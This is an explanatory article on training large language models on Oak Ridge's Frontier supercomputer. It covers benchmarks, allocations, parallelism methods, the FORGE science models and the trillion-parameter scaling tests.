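# Training large language models on Frontier and other TOP500 supercomputers

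## Frontier and how a language model is divided across its processors

Frontier is a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around AMD processors, and the US Department of Energy runs it as a leadership system, meaning one of the largest government-funded supercomputers, on which research projects compete for time. It has traditionally run simulations, such as those of supernovae or cancer cells. In 2023 the laboratory's staff also used it to train a family of science language models called FORGE, and to test how one might train a language model with a trillion parameters. Commercial developers usually do such work on clusters that they own or rent for the purpose, very often with Nvidia's chips and software. Frontier's users work without Nvidia's chips or software, and they wait in a queue to use the machine.

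Frontier entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in first place in May 2022. It scored 1.1 exaflop/s, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second. It was the first listed machine to pass one exaflop/s, according to *Frontier supercomputer hits new highs in third year of exascale* (2024) from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), the part of the laboratory that houses Frontier. On the November 2026 list, Frontier is third, behind LineShine in Shenzhen and El Capitan in California, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

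Frontier is made up of nodes, each a separate computer, linked by HPE's Slingshot network. Holmen (2024), in *Frontier Exascale Architecture AMD MI250x and HPE Slingshot*, counted 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets, and OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* now lists 9,856 nodes. Each node has one ordinary processor and four AMD MI250X cards, and each card has two graphics compute dies (GCDs). Each GCD appears to software as a separate GPU with 64 GB of memory, so a node has eight GPUs and the 9,408-node machine has about 75,000. From here on, "GPU" on Frontier means a GCD.

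The TOP500 score comes from High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that detailed simulations need. Language models train mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less exact but much faster. A GCD peaks at 23.9 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 64-bit work, or 47.9 on its specialised matrix units. Its 16-bit peak is 191.5 TFLOP/s, according to *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023). The gap between 64-bit and 16-bit speeds varies between chip designs, so a machine's TOP500 rank is a poor guide to how fast it can train a model.

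A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, comes somewhat closer to AI arithmetic. It factorises the matrix in low precision, which is most of the work, and then corrects the answer step by step, which Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) call iterative refinement in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*. Frontier reached 11.4 exaflop/s on it in 2024, and LineShine, which has no GPUs, reached 7.92, according to TOP500 (2026). LineShine is therefore about 30% slower than Frontier on this benchmark, although it is about 60% faster on the test that decides the ranking. Lockwood, in *HPL-MxP*, points out that halving the precision of the factorisation roughly doubles the result, and that the rules now forbid anything below 16 bits for that reason. The benchmark also tests only one matrix calculation, while training adds a good deal of communication of kinds that it does not exercise.

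### Getting time on the machine

Researchers apply for time on Frontier in node-hours (one node for one hour). The main route is INCITE, an annual competition open to universities, government laboratories and companies. It awards up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and on Aurora, the exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory (OLCF, *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals*, 2026). The Department of Energy's ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge awards another 30%, and the facilities' directors give out the last 10% at their discretion (INCITE, 2026). According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, applicants for 2027 should expect between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, though individual awards may be higher. Two million node-hours equals about eight and a half days on all of Frontier.

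A project uses its award by running batch jobs. The user specifies how many nodes a job needs and for how long, and the scheduler starts it when enough nodes are available. OLCF limits jobs on 184 nodes or more to 12 hours, jobs on 92 to 183 nodes to 6 hours, and smaller jobs to 2 hours, though a separate queue lets jobs on up to 64 nodes run for 24 hours. Larger jobs get priority because the facility has a mandate to devote much of the machine to work that needs a large part of it. A job that requests 5,645 nodes or more enters the queue as if it had already waited eight days. By the laboratory's own count, jobs on at least a fifth of the nodes used 54% of Frontier's cycles in 2024 (ORNL, 2024).

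A training run that needs weeks on more than 64 nodes therefore has to stop at least every 12 hours, unless OLCF grants an exception. A smaller one can run for up to 24 hours at a time. Before each stop, the program saves a checkpoint, a file with the complete training state, and the next job resumes from it after another wait in the queue. Every node requested counts against the project's allocation for as long as the job runs, even if the GPUs are idle. Crashed jobs also count if the user's own program caused the crash.

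### Parameters, compute and memory

How much of such a machine a model needs follows, roughly, from two formulas. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of similar layers. Each layer represents a token as a list of *d* numbers, and *d* is the model's hidden size. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, and training consists of adjusting them until the model predicts text well. For a model with *L* layers:

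parameters ≈ 12 × *L* × *d*²

The 12 comes from adding up the parameters in one layer's matrices. An attention block, which lets tokens draw information from each other, has four matrices of size *d* × *d*. A feed-forward block, which handles each token separately, widens the token's list of numbers from *d* to 4*d* and narrows it again, using two matrices of 4*d*² parameters each. The total is 4*d*² + 8*d*² = 12*d*². Dash and colleagues reach the same formula differently. They count only three attention matrices, get 11*d*² per layer, and attribute the missing *d*² per layer to the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. In a large model, the table is too small to make up the difference. Their trillion-parameter model has 128 layers and a hidden size of 25,600. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its table would have about 1.3 billion parameters, while the missing *d*²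 per layer adds up to 84 billion. The formula is still sound, and for this model it gives 12 × 128 × 25,600², or 1.007 trillion parameters.

The other formula gives the arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, uses about four. This estimate leaves out some of the work inside attention, which grows with the length of the text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All 9,408 of Frontier's nodes would need 96 days to do this at their 16-bit peak, and no real training run sustains the peak. An INCITE award of 2 million node-hours would provide less than a tenth of the required computation,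 even at peak.

Memory is the more immediate obstacle, since a model that does not fit cannot train at all. In mixed-precision training, the usual method, the GPUs calculate with 16-bit weights but also keep a 32-bit master copy, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. For each parameter they also store a gradient, the number that tells how a small change in that parameter would change the error. Adam, the standard rule for turning gradients into updates, adds two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Published counts disagree about how many of these items to include:

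| Bytes stored for each parameter | 14-byte count | 16-byte count | 20-byte count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 32-bit master weight | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16-bit gradient | – | 2 | 2 |
| 32-bit gradient | 4 | – | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | – | 4 | 4 |
| Total for a trillion parameters | 14 TB | 16 TB | 20 TB |
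| Minimum number of GCDs | 219 | 250 | 313 |

Dash and colleagues itemise the 14-byte count, which looks too low because it includes only one of Adam's two averages. The introduction to the same paper gives 24 TB, with no breakdown, which would fill 375 GCDs. Whichever count is right, the last row is a minimum, because it leaves no room for communication buffers or for activations, the intermediate results that each layer must keep until the backward pass uses them. The Oak Ridge group's final trillion-parameter recipe spread a single copy of the model over 512 GCDs.

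### Dividing the work

In one training step, a batch of text passes forward through the layers, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, the backward pass computes the gradients, and the optimiser updates the weights. There are several ways to divide this work among GPUs, and each requires them to exchange different data.

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and independently runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients through an all-reduce, an operation that combines numbers from every GPU and gives each one the result, and every copy makes the same update. The gradients have to match to keep the copies identical, although Dash and colleagues describe the copies as averaging their loss (the error score) after the forward pass. The exchange is large, with one number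 for every parameter, but it needs to happen only once per update, and much of it can overlap with the backward pass. Data parallelism saves no memory, so if a model does not fit on one GPU, adding more GPUs with a copy each does not help.

Sharded data parallelism removes the duplication. The GPUs still work on different text, but each one permanently stores only a slice of the training state. The most common implementation, ZeRO, has three stages. ZeRO-1 divides the optimiser's data, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 also divides the weights. FSDP, a similar tool in the PyTorch library, divides all three. The master weights and Adam's averages take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO-1 across eight GPUs cuts those 12 bytes to 1.5 on each GPU, which leaves a total of 5.5 bytes per parameter. With ZeRO-1, the GPUs still communicate about once per update. They combine gradients,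 each updates its own slice, and all of them collect the new weights.

GPUs communicate far more often with ZeRO-3. Before running a layer, every GPU gathers the missing slices of that layer from the others. It runs the layer on its own text, deletes the slices it gathered, and repeats the process for the next layer. The backward pass needs the weights again, so the GPUs usually gather each layer twice. Afterwards, each GPU keeps the combined gradients only for its own slice.

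Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, which work on the same text at once. In the feed-forward block, each GPU holds some of the columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It multiplies the input by its columns, then multiplies the result by its rows, which gives a partial result the same size as the full output. An all-reduce adds the partial results together. Attention is even easier to divide because it already consists of separate "heads" that work in parallel, and each GPU can take a few of them. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange activations in every layer, forward and backward, which for 128 layers means hundreds of exchanges per pass. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens and a hidden size of 25,600, each exchange involves about 105 MB in 16-bit numbers. The next layer cannot start until the sum is complete, so Dash and colleagues advise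 against extending tensor parallelism beyond the eight GPUs of one node, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. With 128 layers and four stages, the first GPU (or group of GPUs) holds layers 1 to 32, the next holds 33 to 64, and so on. Stages send only activations forward and the corresponding gradients back. Each transfer is about as large as one exchange in tensor parallelism, but it happens at the three boundaries between stages instead of in all 128 layers.

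The price is idle time. If the whole batch moved through as one block, three of the four stages would always be waiting. So the program splits the batch into micro-batches and sends them in one after another, like cars on an assembly line. The last stage still has nothing to do until the first micro-batch arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. For *p* stages and *m* micro-batches:

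idle fraction = (*p* − 1) / *m*

Suppose each stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch, forward and backward together. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, each stage does *m* units of useful work, but the batch takes *m* + *p* − 1 units, so each stage is idle for *p* − 1 units. With four stages and eight micro-batches, the ratio of idle to useful time is 3/8, or 37.5%, and idle time is 3/11 of the total, about 27%. With 32 micro-batches, the ratio of idle to useful time falls to 3/32, a little over 9%.

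Reordering the work also helps. In the 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") schedule, a stage alternates between the two passes as soon as it can. Dash and colleagues say this reduces the idle fraction, but their formula, roughly *p*/*m*, is almost the same as the basic one. 1F1B clearly saves memory, because a stage can discard a micro-batch's activations early instead of holding those of the whole batch. Interleaving does reduce waiting, by giving each GPU *v* smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. This divides the idle fraction by *v* but multiplies the number of handovers.

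Large runs combine these methods, usually with tensor parallelism inside a node, pipeline stages across nodes, and data parallelism across copies of the model. The total number of GPUs is the number in each tensor-parallel group times the number of pipeline stages times the number of model copies.

### Weak and strong scaling

Weak-scaling and strong-scaling tests measure how well such an arrangement maintains its speed per GPU as the number of GPUs grows. In both, efficiency is the speed per GPU on a large number of GPUs divided by the speed per GPU on a smaller number. A weak-scaling test increases the global batch (all the text processed between two updates) in proportion to the number of GPUs. A strong-scaling test keeps the global batch fixed, so each GPU has less to do as the number of GPUs grows.

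The pipeline formula explains much of why strong scaling is harder. With a model in 16 stages, a global batch of 1,024 sequences and one sequence per micro-batch, four copies of the model get 256 micro-batches each, and the idle fraction is 15/256, about 6%. If the number of copies rises to 32 and the batch stays the same, each copy gets 32 micro-batches and the idle fraction rises to 15/32, about 47%. Speed per GPU falls to about 72% of what it was, even if communication takes no time. If the batch grows eightfold along with the copies, each copy still gets 256 micro-batches, and only the extra time needed to average gradients among more copies can lower the efficiency.

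A high weak-scaling figure is therefore easier to obtain, but it is useful only if the larger batch is worth having. Averaging over more text gives a more reliable gradient, but beyond a certain batch size the updates hardly improve, and a very large batch can make training unstable. Once a team has reached its largest useful batch, any further speedup depends on strong scaling.

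## FORGE and other science models trained on Frontier

Before they trained a science model, Oak Ridge's staff estimated the time and energy needed to train a large language model. In *Evaluation of pre-training large language models on leadership-class supercomputers*, Yin, Dash and colleagues (2023) based their projections on short runs on two of the laboratory's machines: Summit, an older supercomputer with Nvidia V100 GPUs, and Crusher, a small test system with the same kind of nodes as Frontier. For the amount of text, they followed the 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that about 20 tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Training a model with *P* parameters then takes 6 × *P* × 20*P*, or 120*P*², FLOP, so a model twice as large needs four times as much compute. A model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

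The paper's main measurements appear in two sets of readers' notes, *Evaluation of Pre-training LLMs on Supercomputers* (2024) and a summary with the same title as the paper. When training the 175-billion-parameter model, each of Crusher's MI250X cards drew 408 watts and delivered 0.235 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 0.165 on Summit. That is about 96 TFLOP/s per card, a quarter of its peak. At this rate, even with perfect scaling, training the model on all of Frontier would take about 12 days and its GPUs would use about 4.3 gigawatt-hours. The run would take roughly 2.7 million node-hours, more than INCITE tells applicants to expect.

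Yin and colleagues noted that training was over four times as energy-efficient as ordinary simulation, which runs at about 0.052 TFLOP/s per watt. Most of the advantage probably comes from training in 16-bit arithmetic.

At a trillion parameters, the network became the bottleneck. Average power fell to 151 watts per card because the GPUs spent more time communicating. The team used FSDP, which requires each card to exchange about three times the size of the model per step, or 12 TB. A card processing four sequences of 2,048 tokens has 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of work per step. At peak speed this takes 128 seconds, so the network would need to supply 94 GB/s per card to keep up. At 40% of peak, which the team considered achievable, it takes 320 seconds, and 37 GB/s would be enough. (The paper swaps these two bandwidth figures, but its own formula gives the order used here.) Crusher had 25 GB/s per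 card. Yin and colleagues concluded that Frontier was promising for models of GPT-3's size but could not train a trillion-parameter model this way without losing speed.

### FORGE

The same group then trained much smaller models to completion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory said in an article about its language-model work that it trains its own models because private companies hold most of the data and processors needed, and because the conditions they set limit research and make results hard to verify. A laboratory that trains its own model can publish the weights, the data and the method.

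The team introduced its models in *FORGE* (2023), by Yin, Dash, Wang and Shankar. The training corpus held 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles, an average of under 1,300 tokens per article, so most entries must have been abstracts. According to the project's code repository, the text came from CORE, a collection of open-access papers; the Microsoft Academic Graph; AMiner; arXiv; and 6 million Scopus abstracts (Yin, Dash and colleagues, *FORGE*). The laboratory later released the tokenized corpus as *Tokenized Data for FORGE Foundation Models*.

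FORGE uses the GPT-NeoX architecture, an open-source relative of GPT-3 with three changes. It marks the position of each token by rotating the vectors that attention compares, where GPT-3 adds a separate position vector. It runs the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer side by side instead of one after the other. And all its layers are dense, while some of GPT-3's skip part of the attention calculation. OLCF lists three sizes:

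| Model | Parameters | Layers | Hidden size | Corpus tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE-S | 1.44 billion | 24 | 2,064 | 178 |
| FORGE-M | 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 20 |
| FORGE-L | 22.4 billion | 48 | 6,144 | 11 |

The paper's abstract gives a size of "up to 26B parameters", which is almost certainly wrong for the models the team released. The repository also gives 22.4 billion for the largest. The parameter formula supports this figure, since 12 × 48 × 6,144² is 21.7 billion and the tables that convert between tokens and vectors account for the rest. OLCF's change log for 7 November 2023 lists a "minor correction for FORGE model size", without giving the old or new number.

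By the Chinchilla rule, the corpus suits the 13-billion-parameter model almost exactly and is too small for FORGE-L. The team also released versions of the two smaller models trained on 10 to 30 billion tokens, which let others compare the effects of model size and data size. Each of six more models has 1.44 billion parameters and covers a single field. The materials-science model had only 15 billion tokens of training data, and the social-science model had 90 billion.

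*Democratizing AI* (Singh et al., 2025) has the best published summary of the scaling tests, in a comparison table. FORGE's largest test ran the 1.44-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GCDs, with a global batch of 16.8 million tokens. It reached about 112.6 PFLOP/s in total, or 55 TFLOP/s per GCD (29% of peak). This was the easy case for a network because the model fits on one GCD and needs only data parallelism.

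FORGE-L was slower. OLCF's reference run processed 261,000 tokens per second on 128 nodes, which is enough to work out the cost of training it:

- Time: 257 billion tokens ÷ 261,000 per second ≈ 985,000 seconds, or 11.4 days.
- Compute: 6 × 22.4 billion × 257 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP.
- Speed: 3.5 × 10²² FLOP ÷ 985,000 seconds ≈ 35 petaflop/s, or 34 TFLOP/s on each of 1,024 GCDs, 18% of peak.
- Allocation: 128 nodes × 274 hours ≈ 35,000 node-hours.

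A complete FORGE-L run would use about 7% of a 500,000-node-hour INCITE award, though Frontier's present queue limits would split it into at least 46 consecutive jobs. The training speed left room for improvement, since Dash and colleagues reached about 38% of peak with a 22-billion-parameter model later in 2023. If each GPU card drew 434 watts on average, as in the group's next project, the cards would use about 61 megawatt-hours.

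According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2024), the team tested FORGE on question answering, classification (such as assigning a paper to its field) and regression (predicting numbers). The FORGE paper's abstract reports results equal or superior to those of comparable models, which it does not name. The sample of generated text in the repository is less impressive because it drops small words throughout. Asked to continue a sentence about high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar proportions, a FORGE model wrote that "there has been much interest the use of such materials". A scientist would have had to correct such text before using it, though this is a single example from a model not tuned for conversation.

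### A test for Frontier's successor

FORGE is also one of six benchmark programs that OLCF chose to represent its users' work in the competition to build Discovery, Frontier's successor. Four of the others simulate molecules, turbulence, subatomic particles and electrons in solids, and the last uses a neural network to help steer neutron-scattering experiments. The Department of Energy invited proposals for the project, which OLCF calls OLCF-6, in 2024, with a deadline of 30 August and delivery planned for 2027 or early 2028 (insideHPC, 2024).

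The score is the number of tokens processed per second over the whole training run. Bidders must use FORGE-L's architecture, the supplied tokenizer vocabulary, all 257 billion tokens and either the Adam or LAMB optimiser. They may choose the learning rate and batch size. A huge batch could make the score misleading, because it keeps GPUs busy even if the model learns less from each token. OLCF therefore suggests a final loss below 1.67, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely next tokens.

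Bidders may run a "ported" version, with few changes to the code, and an "optimized" version, with aggressive changes that leave the underlying algorithms intact. In its answers to bidders, OLCF asked for current results on each benchmark, an account of the optimisations, and projections to future hardware. The projections were needed because the winning machine did not yet exist. FORGE tests low-precision arithmetic, communication and energy use together.

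### GPT-NeoX against LLaMA

The group next examined whether FORGE's architecture had been a good choice. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (Yin, Bose and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-NeoX with LLaMA, the architecture of Meta's open models. Published models of the two kinds differ in training data as well as design, so their scores don't show which design is better. The team therefore trained models of both kinds, called MatGPT, on the same 15 billion tokens of materials science, taken from 26.5 million abstracts and 300,000 full papers, at 1.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The two architectures have identical attention blocks, but LLaMA's feed-forward block has three matrices instead of GPT-NeoX's two. LLaMA also uses a simpler method to keep the numbers in each layer within a steady range.

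Neither GPT-NeoX nor LLaMA was clearly better overall. LLaMA had a slightly lower loss when trained with LAMB and a batch of 4 million tokens, but this led to little advantage on nine sets of exam-style questions. Without examples in the prompt, the smaller GPT-NeoX model was marginally better on four sets and the smaller LLaMA model on two. Among the larger models, LLaMA was better on two sets and the rest were level. With a few worked examples in the prompt, each architecture was ahead on three sets.

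The batch-size result was more useful for a machine like Frontier. LAMB is a variant of Adam that adjusts the update size separately for each layer, which is meant to keep very large batches from harming the model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with about 2% lower loss using LAMB and a batch of 4 million tokens than using Adam and a batch of 1 million. Because the runs differed in both optimizer and batch size, the result does not isolate the effect of either, but it shows that a batch four times larger need not harm the model.

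The shape of the model affected its speed more than its architecture did. Among models of about a billion parameters, speed ranged from 58 to 76 TFLOP/s per GCD, and the fastest had attention heads whose size was a multiple of 8, which suits AMD's matrix units. FORGE-S has heads of size 86, which is not a multiple of 8. The team also tried flash attention, which calculates attention in small blocks so that the GPU doesn't have to write a large table of scores to main memory. The second version of flash attention increased speed by 19% on average and reached 84 TFLOP/s in the best case, about 44% of peak. Flash attention also let the model train on sequences of 32,768 tokens, whereas it had previously run out of memory beyond 8,192.

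On 256 GCDs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in 4.1 hours and used 0.23 megawatt-hours. The larger model took 16.5 hours and 0.91 megawatt-hours. These times are about twice as long as training on 15 billion tokens would take at the reported speeds of 80.5 and 75.9 TFLOP/s per GCD. Two passes over the corpus would account for the difference.

Yin and colleagues then used the models to help predict a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. This is usually done with a graph neural network, which represents the crystal as a network of connected atoms. The team gave MatGPT only the chemical formula and attached its internal numerical representation of the formula to the graph network's output. MatGPT writes no text in this setup, so it cannot make up a false statement. The average error fell from 0.215 to 0.197 electronvolts, or 8%. MatSciBERT, an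 earlier and far smaller language model for materials science, had already reduced the error to 0.204, so most of the gain did not depend on a model of MatGPT's size.

### From text to atoms and weather

By 2024 the laboratory was shifting its attention to models that learn directly from scientific data. The slides for *Advancing Scientific Research with AI* (Balaprakash, 2024) present Oak Ridge's large models for materials, weather and fluid flow alongside the trillion-parameter tests, but do not mention FORGE.

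HydraGNN is a graph neural network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Chemists normally calculate these with density functional theory, which is accurate but slow. In *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data*, Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained HydraGNN on 467 million structures from 16 datasets. The datasets use different approximations and give inconsistent energies, so the model has a shared core and a separate output network for each dataset. The team tried 574 configurations, then trained the best four for equal time on 2,048 nodes. The winning configuration had the third-lowest loss in the first round, but it was the only one of the four to complete 100 passes over the data in the time allowed. The resulting model has 12.2 million parameters and screened 1.1 billion structures on Frontier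 in about 50 seconds.

HydraGNN's accuracy varied across tests. On 150 strained molecules, the pretrained model had an error of 0.68 electronvolts after further training, compared with 2.02 for the best rival. A HydraGNN trained from scratch had an error of 0.87, so pretraining explains only a small part of that lead. Pretraining made the results worse for the molecule uracil, and on perovskite crystals a rival called MACE had less than a sixth of HydraGNN's error. HydraGNN also needs precise arithmetic, so Frontier's strength in 64-bit work matters. In one test of further training, the error was 0.227 electronvolts per atom in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.684 in 16-bit.

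ORBIT-2 turns coarse climate data into detailed regional maps, a task called downscaling. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) scaled it to 10 billion parameters on 32,768 GPUs, with a sustained speed of up to 1.8 exaflop/s and strong-scaling efficiency of 92 to 98%. In an ordinary transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length, which rules out very detailed maps. ORBIT-2 divides the map into tiles and applies attention within each, so the computation grows only in proportion to the map's size. At a resolution of 7 km, its output accounted for 98 to 99% of the variation in observed data.

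### Who used FORGE, and was training on papers enough?

There is little public evidence that scientists used FORGE. The paper had nine citations in the Scopus database by mid-2026, and the earlier cost study had 17. Reviews such as *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) cite FORGE, but a citation does not mean that anyone ran the model. The clearest reuse came from Oak Ridge, which built MatGPT on FORGE's code and made FORGE-L a hardware benchmark. Some laboratories may have used the models without publishing anything about it.

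When the team planned FORGE, there was a reasonable case for training on papers alone. Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2022) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found in *Foundation Models of Scientific Knowledge for Chemistry* that models trained from scratch on scientific text did better on tasks in their field than general models adapted to it. But the general model in that comparison was GPT-2, from 2019, and general models improved quickly afterwards. The supply of papers is also limited. FORGE's 200 million articles gave 257 billion tokens, about an eightieth of the 20 trillion needed for a trillion-parameter model under the Chinchilla rule.

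Later developers mostly started from general text. *SciLitLLM* (2024) reports that Galactica, a science model with 6.7 billion parameters, failed to follow task instructions accurately, while the general model Llama 3.1 missed important scientific terms. Galactica's weakness may be the easier to fix, since developers can teach a model to follow instructions after its main training, but the usual approach became to train a general model further on science. Argonne's AuroraGPT project collected some 13 terabytes of mostly general web text to go with its scientific papers, according to slides by Thakur, *AuroraGPT*. For its model Genesis-Science-1, the Energy Department is working with Arcee, a company that had already trained large general models.

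A direct test would train two models of equal size with equal compute, one only on papers and the other on general text and then papers, and evaluate both on the same scientific tasks. None of this evidence comes from such a test. The MatGPT study used a similar method, but it trained both of its architectures only on papers.

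## Trillion-parameter tests and runs across most of Frontier

The largest FORGE model has 22.4 billion parameters. In December 2023, Dash and colleagues, a group that included three of FORGE's four developers, published a study of how to train a model about 45 times that size, with about a trillion parameters. They wanted to know how fast Frontier could train such a model, and they stopped each run once they had measured its speed.

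### Moving the software to AMD processors

The team chose Megatron-DeepSpeed, Microsoft's extension of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, because it could combine tensor, pipeline and sharded data parallelism. Both programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU computing, but Frontier uses AMD's counterpart, ROCm.

The team ported the program by using a tool called hipify to translate the CUDA code into HIP, AMD's similar language. DeepSpeed normally compiles some of its routines when training starts, but this failed under ROCm, so the team compiled them all in advance. A new launch script gave every process the address of the first node so the processes could find each other. AMD's developers helped supply a ROCm version of APEX, Nvidia's library for mixed-precision training, and the team adapted both versions of flash attention. A plugin from Amazon made RCCL, AMD's library for communication between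 GPUs, more stable on Frontier's network.

This work didn't require a new algorithm. In *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, Lockwood (2024) considered the port to AMD hardware more important than the size of the model, because earlier demonstrations at this scale had all used Nvidia hardware.

### One setting at a time

The first tests each changed one setting and held the others fixed. For tensor parallelism, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one node with eight GPUs, splitting each layer across one, two, four or eight of them. Training slowed with every increase. The two GPUs on one card exchange data at 200 GB/s in each direction, GPUs on different cards at 100 GB/s, and GPUs in different nodes at 25 GB/s. The test used only one node, so the advice to keep tensor parallelism inside a node is based on these bandwidths, not on a measured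 slowdown across nodes.

The pipeline tests agreed with the formula for idle time. Adding stages slowed training when the global batch was fixed at 128 sequences, but speed held steady when the batch grew in proportion to the number of stages. A larger batch also sped up training of both the 22-billion and the trillion-parameter models, because it gave the pipeline more micro-batches to work on. But Dash and colleagues noted that if each copy of the model needs a large batch, there is less room to add copies and so to use more of the machine.

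### What the automated search contributed

The team then used DeepHyper, a program that searches for good settings automatically, on a 175-billion-parameter model. DeepHyper uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from past trials which combination to try next. It had 128 nodes, and each trial ran on 12 or 16 of them for up to 20 minutes. The search covered these settings:

- tensor parallelism across 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs
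- 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 pipeline stages
- 4 to 20 sequences per micro-batch
- 5 or 10 micro-batches per update for each copy of the model
- ZeRO-1 on or off

Many trials failed, mostly because they ran out of memory. According to Balaprakash, a model of this size needs at least 55 GCDs, and only four of the 24 pairings of tensor and pipeline settings spread it over that many, though ZeRO-1 would let some of the others fit. DeepHyper learned to avoid the failures, and its best result was 22 "FLOPS", presumably TFLOP/s per GPU, or 11% of peak.

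The team's final recipe for the same model reached 69.2 TFLOP/s, more than three times as much. It uses one sequence per micro-batch and 640 micro-batches per update, both outside the range of the search. The number of micro-batches could explain most of the gain. With 16 stages, the GPUs would be idle for 15/25 of the time, or 60%, with 10 micro-batches, compared with about 2% with 640.

The search ranked the settings by how much they affected speed, with micro-batch size first, followed by tensor parallelism, pipeline stages, the number of nodes and ZeRO-1. The published ranking gives only the size of each effect, not its direction, so the team could not have learned from it that micro-batches should be smaller. The recipe seems to have come more from the simple pipeline tests than from the search, although in OLCF's *Frontier could fuel the next generation of AI for open science*, Balaprakash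 called the automation a highlight of the work. Lockwood thought that commercial developers would learn little from the ranking, since they already knew how each kind of parallelism behaves, but that scientists would benefit from having the recipe written down.

### The trillion-parameter recipe

The final settings and results were:

| | 22 billion parameters | 175 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
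| GPUs sharing each layer | – | 4 | 8 |
| Pipeline stages | – | 16 | 64 |
| GCDs per copy of the model | – | 64 | 512 |
| Sequences per update, per copy | – | 640 | 1,600 |
| TFLOP/s per GCD | 73.5 | 69.2 | 61.2 |
| Percentage of peak | 38.38% | 36.14% | 31.96% |
| Weak-scaling efficiency | – | 100% on 1,024 GCDs | 100% on 3,072 GCDs |
| Strong-scaling efficiency | – | 89.93% on 1,024 GCDs | 87.05% on 3,072 GCDs |

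The trillion-parameter model has 128 layers divided into 64 stages. Each stage holds two layers on one node, so a full copy of the model takes 64 nodes. Each GCD stores about 2 billion parameters, which take up 31 GB at 16 bytes each, or about half of the GCD's memory. ZeRO-1 reduces this when there are several copies of the model. The recipe also uses FlashAttention-2, which raised speed by up to 30%, and activation checkpointing, which discards most activations after the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass.

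Dash and colleagues report hardware FLOP/s, which count every calculation the chips perform, and say that these closely match the arithmetic the model requires. But checkpointing that repeats the whole forward pass should make the hardware figure about a third higher than the required arithmetic. If the reported speeds include that repetition, the useful speed of the trillion-parameter model was closer to 46 TFLOP/s, or 24% of peak.

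The scaling tests added copies of the model. On 3,072 GCDs there were six copies, with a global batch of 9,600 sequences, or 19.7 million tokens. The 100% weak-scaling efficiency is less impressive than it sounds because the test went only from two copies to six. At the measured speed, one update takes about ten minutes, and the copies average their gradients only once in that time. In the strong-scaling test, the copies shared a fixed batch of about 8,000 sequences. The pipeline formula accounts for only three or four of the 13 percentage points of efficiency lost, so communication or other overheads probably caused most of the remaining loss.

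### Ten updates out of a million

The trillion-parameter performance test lasted ten iterations, or ten updates of the weights. In the abstract of the conference version, Dash and colleagues write that they trained the models for "only tens of iterations". OLCF says the training took a few hours and used about 100 million tokens, which it calls a ten-thousandth of the data needed. That would be correct if full training took one trillion tokens, but for the 20 trillion that the study uses as its example, the fraction is one in 200,000. Feiyi Wang, one of the team's leaders, said it "didn't get anywhere near the finish line", and the team did not finish training any of the models.

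The trillion-parameter test used 3,072 GCDs on 1,536 cards in 384 nodes, about 4% of Frontier. Data Center Knowledge's *AI's New Frontier* (2024) reported that the laboratory had trained a trillion-parameter model on 8% of the machine, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model* put the same percentage in its headline. The 8% figure comes from dividing 3,072 GCDs by Frontier's 37,888 cards, each of which has two GCDs.

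A full run would take far longer. The following are calculations from the measured speed, for 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

- On 3,072 GCDs: 1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3,072 × 61.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 20 years.
- On all 75,264 GCDs, with perfect scaling: about 300 days, or ten months.
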